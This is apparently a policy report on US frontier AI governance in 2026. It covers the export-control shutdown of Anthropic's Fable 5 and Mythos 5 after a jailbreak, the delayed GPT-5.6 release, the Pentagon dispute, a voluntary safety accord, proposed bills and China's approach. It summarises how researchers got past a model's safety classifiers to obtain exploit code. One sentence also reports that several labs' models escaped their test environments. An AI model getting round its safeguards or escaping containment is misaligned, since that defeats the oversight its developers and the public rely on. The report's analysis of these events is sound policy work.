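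Some of the objections come from people who support the NSA's role. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on June 26 that the agency's expertise was critical, but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish as much as possible. He argued that CAISI's reports help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

CAISI still published some of its work on Chinese models, including its July assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that it had stopped reporting on Chinese propaganda and censorship in those models, although the 2025 AI plan directed it to study both. As a result, the American public can read a government assessment of a Chinese model's hacking ability, but not one that covers the newest American models.

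## When do governments restrict who may use a model?

Officials who think a model is dangerous can ask its developer to limit who may use it, or look for legal authority to require it. The US government did both in June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from using its two newest models, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back a model it was about to release. By then the Pentagon had also spent months trying to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products, in a dispute that began when the company limited what the armed forces could do with Claude.

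### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, day by day

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

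On Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, which probably made the warning more credible. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to the company's side, they gave it 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take down both models but did not describe the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, as it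 announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick worried that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). But Axios reported that Anthropic was already barring users in adversary countries, so the order mostly affected Americans and their allies. UK AISI lost access to the models while testing them, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026).

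On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners". Foreign employees of Anthropic and these partners could use it too, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. About 100 American organisations got access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again from July 1. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when the company's other Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

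In his letter of June 30, which The Indian Express (2026) quotes from Reuters, Lutnick named three conditions that Anthropic had agreed to. Anthropic would look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases". The last condition is the broadest because it covers future models as well as these.

Anthropic described its commitments in more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas that matter to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

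### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government did not publish its evidence. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

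Anthropic had much to gain from that result. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and she also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask, and that defenders need models that answer them.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. The harmless demonstration doesn't entirely refute him, because a method that produces something minor at first might produce something worse after attackers have worked on it for a week, and officials had little time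 to find out. That possibility is a reasonable argument for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for cutting off British testers and Canadian programmers.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that a jailbreak has to get through this safety margin before it reaches anything dangerous. Anthropic believes Amazon's method got past the classifiers only for requests within this margin. During the shutdown, it trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks ordinary coding requests more often.

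Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more innocent requests than attacks. Suppose 100 out of a million requests come from attackers, and a classifier catches 99 percent of those but wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It would block 99 attacks and about 10,000 innocent requests. People who defend networks would probably be affected most, since their questions look most like an attacker's.

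Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily other people could find the method. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first measure. On June 12 the two sides had no agreed scale and were arguing about words such as "narrow" and "grave".

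### Can using a model count as an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department applies through its Export Administration Regulations. Their deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer may therefore need an export licence to give controlled source code to a Chinese colleague, even if both are in California. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents.

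The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never sent one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

The legal dispute is mostly about what counts as a "release". Fable 5's users send questions over the internet and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein notes that the House evidently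 thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distilling it, so access amounts to release. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule covers only a program's source code, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct something like it from the finished program. This comparison is good on the wording of the rule but less convincing on the facts, because distillation at scale may be a much more practical way to copy a product than reverse engineering.

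Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers two narrower theories. The first would control the model's weights, which are clearly technology. But the weights stay on the company's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Under the second, a single answer might be an export if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, including a Canadian's request for help with a spreadsheet, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

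The provisions Lutnick cited also fit the order badly. One covers military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he barred foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" three days after the order, before the letter became public. The later Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain".

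One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order on June 23. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada who could no longer use the models. It asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic, which was negotiating with the government at the time, did not join the case. Legion dropped the suit after Lutnick lifted the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

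The suit therefore ended without a ruling on the theory, and a future Commerce Secretary could send the same kind of letter. A developer that loses sales every day has a strong reason to make a deal before a judge decides whether the order was lawful.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI complied the next day, starting with around 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave officials the names of customers and received their feedback.

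OpenAI did not think the strongest version, Sol, had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on July 9, which was 13 days after the limited launch.

The company called the delay a short-term step and said this sort of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Sam Altman did not object to thorough safety tests, but he wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to CNA.

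A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointing out that Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing. A week earlier, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Both statements can technically be true, because Anthropic was under an order and OpenAI was not. But OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after its main competitor had refused and lost its best product overnight. After that shutdown, an administration official also told Axios that anything at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration first.

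The administration reportedly then extended its influence to early access in general. On July 17 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was now using a programme called Gold Eagle to decide which organisations could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House described participation as voluntary, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

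Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, complains that it has no consistent rules. Their objection matters more for early access than for most products, because a bank that gets a new model two months before its competitors can repair flaws that the competitors don't know they have. If officials leave a bank out, it has no published criteria to appeal to.

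### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the Pentagon dispute, the company set the limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow two of these, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, Trump and Hegseth ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, declared the company a supply chain risk, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. Judge Rita Lin describes these measures in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the first measures.

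Supporters of the Pentagon argue that an army can't depend on a supplier that reserves the right to forbid lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks that reserving this right creates uncertainty during a mission. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which nobody disputed it could do, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work such as payroll.

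Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, which disagreed. On August 27 Judge Lin permanently blocked one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She noted that, days before declaring Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Officials were also still discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with the company.

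On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers any supplier able to "manipulate" its software, whether or not it means harm. The judges thought Anthropic met that test because it trains Claude and could in theory send out updates. They also found that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because Anthropic had spoken out. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the same reasoning could apply to many other suppliers. It could apply to any AI developer, since they can all change their own models.

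Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to hear it. Unless the full court reverses the decision, contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop if the Pentagon tells them to.

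With this restriction, the Pentagon gave up a model that its own analysts valued because it wanted suppliers that would not refuse any lawful request. The restriction did not keep anything from China. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told the appeals court that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI, according to Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

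### Does restriction protect a lead?

Keeping a model from rivals and criminals brings an advantage only if the model would let them do something they can't already do. Mythos Preview probably met that condition in April, when no other known model could build attacks as well. The ability Amazon demonstrated in June probably did not, if a Chinese model also had it. The full abilities of Mythos 5 were worth protecting, but nobody has shown that Amazon's method gave access to them.

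A ban based on nationality is also easy to evade. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that people can sign up for a model with an email address, hide their location, or ask an American to forward the answers. Anthropic's complete shutdown prevented these workarounds but also cut off every legitimate user.

Distillation is a better argument for restriction, because a rival has to query a model to distill it. Kimi K3, which the White House claims Moonshot distilled from Fable, came out on July 16, when Fable had been on sale for less than three weeks in total. If the claim is true, a few weeks of access were enough, and restricting a model after its launch may be too late.

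The harms are easier to see. Customers went without Fable for nearly 19 days. With an American lead of four to eight months, they lost 8 to 16 percent of the time in which they could expect to have a better model than anyone in China. People using Mythos 5 for defensive work on software flaws lost two weeks. Anthropic's foreign researchers could not use the company's best models, and Rozenshtein warns that a lasting rule like this would make it very hard for American developers to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

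Foreign customers also learned that Washington could cut them off on a Friday evening without telling them why. R Street calls this an effective advertisement for building AI elsewhere. The cutoff may have helped Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are somewhat worse but keep working whatever the Commerce Department decides. The administration wants the world to adopt American AI, so it has more to lose from such a cutoff than a government that only wanted to keep its technology at home.

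Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) takes no side on the technical facts but objects that officials had no standard way to check one company's claim about another's product, and no remedy between doing nothing and a shutdown.

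The delay to GPT-5.6 did less damage than the recall of Fable 5, partly because it was about a third shorter. Also, no customer had yet built a business on GPT-5.6, CAISI had time to test it, and rivals had no public version to distil. If officials restrict a model, they should do it before the launch. But few people notice a two-week delay, so officials who delay a model for a bad reason are less likely to have to explain themselves.

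## Should protections be voluntary or required by law?

By the autumn of 2026, the US government had delayed one frontier model and forced another off the market without a law written for that purpose. Many members of Congress and some of the companies wanted such a law, but Trump chose a written promise instead.

### The accord of September 29

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Five sent their chief executives, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

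1. Internal controls that monitor a model during training and use, especially for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

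The wording about breaking into other systems came after a summer in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had got out of their test environments.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method, so each company chooses its own auditor and largely decides how the testing is done. The auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government what they found. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The document leaves room for a law later, saying "it may make sense to codify these steps", according to Republic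 World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

On December 3, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, CNA reported. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the internal controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines make the promise easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators by mid-November, so the third layer may change little for them.

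A company that broke its promise might still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against firms that deceive their customers, and has done so when firms broke their own privacy policies. It could try to do the same to companies that break the accord, though such vague commitments would be hard to enforce.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include the FTC's chairman and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force coordinates policy and has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Financial Express reports that it will also examine how the government learns about AI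 incidents and recommend better ways to respond under existing legal powers. The accord's last deadline falls a day before the report is due, so Clayton should be able to say whether the companies met their commitments.

Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," in an interview quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He argued that coming second would increase the dangers from adversaries, and that being first would help the United States deal with them. The repairs that American companies made with Mythos Preview support his argument. But the first country to build a model also tends to have the first accidents with it, as OpenAI did at Hugging Face. Clayton's remark is a good reason to want protections that work, but it doesn't settle whether the law should require them.

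Clayton had already told CNBC that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with AI's harms. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the same interview, in which he compared AI to aviation, where the country promoted the industry and safety together, and to the financial markets he once regulated. Both comparisons count against self-policing. Federal officials have licensed pilots and certified aircraft since the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which aviation businesses wanted because they thought a safer industry would attract more customers. Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish audited accounts, and the government can punish them for lying.

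### What the legal proposals would require

California, New York and Illinois already require some protections under their own frontier safety laws. Congress has been working on a federal version since June. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would make large developers publish safety plans and submit to checks by private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that this power extends to models used only inside the company. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and three of the four kinds of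 incident involve no actual harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two proposals from early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies' own staff used them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Under the draft, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

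OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes milder rules. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to test the most capable models before public release and recommend improvements, but the developer would make the final decision. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Rasser, whose main example is the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, wants Congress to create a security review agency with emergency powers designed for AI and protections against capture by industry. Allied countries might eventually recognise its reviews.

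| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers review | What the government can block | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company | Training or deploying a frontier model | Nothing | Signed September 29 |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, with private verifiers | Duties on large developers, plus incidents | Models that pose a catastrophic risk | July version in a House committee; Trahan has revised it |
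| MONITOR Act | A Commerce regulator, with private verifiers | A planned release | Any release without approval | Schiff announced its introduction on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators | Internal or external use | Dangerous releases, and growth beyond set limits | Discussion draft |
| OpenAI | The developer, after tests by CAISI | A planned public release | Nothing | Company proposal, June 2 |
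| Rasser | A new review agency | A security concern | Whatever its emergency powers cover | Expert proposal, July 23 |

All of these depend on tests that are still poor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the main requirements in OpenAI's plan rely on evaluation methods that nobody has developed yet. A regulator without good tests must either approve models on weak evidence or hold back safe ones. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* cites the same gap as a reason to license private verifiers, because a proper market for their work would attract money and talent to the problem. It might, but verifiers that compete for developers' business would also have a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this risk by asking Congress's auditors to report every year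 on whether the verifiers remain independent.

### Would a law slow American developers?

Any rule that makes a company wait for a decision can slow it down, and the length of the wait depends heavily on the number of testers. Suppose five developers each finish a new model every three months, and one team of testers needs 30 days for each. The developers would produce 20 models a year, and the team could test about 12. Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, eight models would still be waiting at the end of the year, and the last would wait about eight months, as long as the higher estimates of the American lead over China. Under OpenAI's rule, a similar number would go on sale without a finished test. A second team of testers would prevent the backlog.

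Testers cost much less than the models they test. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times its regular budget. Congress can therefore avoid much of the delay by paying for enough testers, if CAISI can hire them.

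Requiring a review before internal use could shrink a developer's lead more than requiring one before release. If only customers have to wait 30 days for each model, the company's researchers can still use it to build the next one. If the researchers have to wait too, a three-month cycle could stretch to four months, and after a year the developer would be up to three months behind where it would have been. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. The SAFE AI Act allows for some loss of speed so that officials can examine models that companies never release, which the June executive order may not cover.

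Some Republicans worry more about state laws. Representative Erin Houchin said in June that the country should not fall behind China because of a "patchwork of fifty different state laws". The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state rules, and OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety. But OpenAI's paper describes the approaches in California, New York and Illinois as harmonised, so a patchwork of frontier safety laws is mostly a prediction. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. The three current bills would all leave stronger state laws in place.

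### Protecting careful companies

Schiff argues that voluntary rules put careful companies at a disadvantage. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he told a technology conference on October 8 that there was "too much profit motive" and "too much of a collective action problem". A developer that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would rather be careful. Armstrong and his colleagues modelled this competitive pressure. A law requiring every developer to run the tests removes this reason to skip them.

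The accord only partly protects careful companies from careless competitors. A signatory can see that its competitors have hired auditors, but not how strict those auditors are, and companies that didn't sign have promised nothing. An American law would not bind a developer that operates only in China. But the closest competition is between American companies. In November, OpenAI caught up with Anthropic's record score within eight days, while the best Chinese models were months behind. For now, a careful American company therefore has more to fear from careless American competitors than from careless Chinese ones.

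### Speed and arbitrary power

Informal pressure works much faster than legislation. The six executives signed the accord 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Obernolte and Trahan published their 269-page draft on June 4 and split it into 11 bills to get it through committee, but by September 17 none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called this "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

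The weakness of pressure is that it depends on whom officials listen to. In June, one company's warning about a competitor's product led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day. Opponents of a new agency say industry would capture it or politicians would misuse it. Rasser replies that the government is already more vulnerable to this without an agency, because it can base its decisions on claims that nobody has independently checked. His argument is stronger, since a statute can specify what evidence officials need and give companies a way to appeal.

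A law would still leave officials a lot of discretion. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". But the department that shut down Fable 5 could decide which models meet that description for a year and a half before most of the bill's other rules applied.

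### Who gains from regulation?

Trump finds it suspicious that AI companies want rules. On September 14 he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". They may expect the rules to hurt other companies more. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.2 percent of a $10 billion budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors try to avoid this by covering only developers that spend heavily on AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. That protects start-ups, though a growing company would face the full cost once it spent enough to be covered.

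The clearest signs of self-interest in 2026 are in proposals for weak rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. OpenAI's plan would leave release decisions to developers and remove state laws they would otherwise have to obey. The consumer group Public Citizen said large technology companies were "celebrating" the June draft, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward*.

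The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the draft's audits and data-sharing rules. It puts the penalty at $1 million per violation, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford. The December bills would constrain large developers more, because officials could stop a release and stronger state laws would remain in force.

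### What the new Congress may change

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would have to reintroduce them.

The new majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent. Committees could demand the testing framework the White House has not published, or ask the accord's signatories under oath what their auditors found. A new law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house, which would almost certainly require many Republican votes. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far. More money for CAISI may be easier to get, because Congress can put it in a spending bill that the president wants for other reasons.

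If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, most of it would take effect around the end of 2028, shortly before Trump leaves office. During that 18-month wait, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold at the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026. Standards written into the law in 2027 would probably be out of date before they applied, so Congress would have to let the regulator revise them.

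## Does China draw the same conclusions?

American officials who oppose a slowdown usually assume that China is in the same race and would take advantage of any American delay. That assumption is more likely to be right if China's leaders also think the best model brings decisive power. Their statements and spending suggest that they care most about putting AI to use, but that they have begun to worry about American models.

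### Adoption first

Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, Kyle Chan told a House committee on April 16 (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). He thinks they see AI as a general-purpose technology for improving factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, which is the aim of the "AI Plus" programme. They particularly emphasise robots, because China already makes most of the parts. The Chinese company Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and AI for robots is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

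JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring an advantage nobody can take away, and China as betting on spreading cheaper, good-enough models through its own economy and much of the developing world. This contrast is useful but slightly too simple, since Trump has also ordered officials to promote American AI abroad, and China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American chip controls.

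Necessity may also explain much of China's preference. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. On average, each American company would therefore spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. A government whose companies can't match that spending has good reason to look for a race they can win, and China's preference might change if chips became plentiful.

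### Signs that China wants the frontier too

China is trying hard to make its own chips, an effort Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. Chinese-made AI chips took nearly 41 percent of the domestic market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent before 2023. Huawei is expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. But Chinese plants can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they use older ones in a way that spoils more chips and raises costs. China's push for its own chips is weak evidence that it is seeking the most capable models, because a country needs chips to run models as well as to train them.

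Some Chinese companies do want to build the best models. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching artificial general intelligence. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Alibaba announced plans in September 2026 for models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

It is harder to tell how much the state helps Chinese start-ups. Chan describes them as short of capital as well as chips, which suggests that Beijing isn't funding a race on the American scale. Beijing does want to keep them Chinese. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts.

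China's reaction to Mythos Preview is better evidence that its leaders worry about the frontier. In April, few Chinese observers openly doubted Anthropic's account of the model, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that by August, officials in Beijing feared the model could become a weapon against China and asked why Anthropic was denying them access for ordinary purposes (The Business Times, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*).

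On September 13 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not claim that anyone had used them against China. *中國國安部長：AI有影響中國政治安全及洩密風險* (聯合新聞網) reports that he called AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and urged China to seize the initiative. Citing the war in Iran, he argued that whoever's algorithms detect finer detail, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will control the battlefield.

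Chen's claim is narrower than the American belief in a decisive advantage, since an army can control a battlefield without being able to dominate every other country. He also runs a ministry that gains authority from threats like these. Chinese diplomats sound different. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that two days after Chen's article appeared, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said no single country could develop effective solutions alone. Chen's article is probably the better guide to how Chinese officials think, because he was writing in a journal for them.

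Much less is publicly known about China's armed forces. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to help carry them out. Outsiders can't tell whether the army or Chen's ministry has a frontier model of its own, or what Xi and his colleagues tell each other about the value of having one.

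### What Chinese regulators test

The Chinese government has had formal power over model releases for years. Since August 15, 2023, its Interim Measures on generative AI have required a security assessment and registration for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Most popular chatbots fall into this category. Companies must also uphold "core socialist values" and explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors.

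The measures don't cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without registering it, much as an American one could under Trump's order.

A technical standard from 2024 shows what the assessments tested for. It listed 31 risks, beginning with incitement to overthrow the state and including discrimination, commercial offences and violations of privacy. Testers had to sample at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. None of the 31 risks concerned a model's ability to break into a network or help someone make a biological weapon.

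A test like this measures only which questions a model answers. CAISI also tests what a model could do without its safeguards. Omitting that second test matters more in China, because developers there publish many of their best models, and anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing.

Chinese officials have been adding other dangers to their guidance since 2024. The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 raised the possibility that a future AI might copy itself and seek power, according to NDTV's *Explained*. TC260, a national standards committee, released the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on September 14. Its preface warns of automated cyberattacks and of models that have begun to improve themselves at an accelerating pace, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control.

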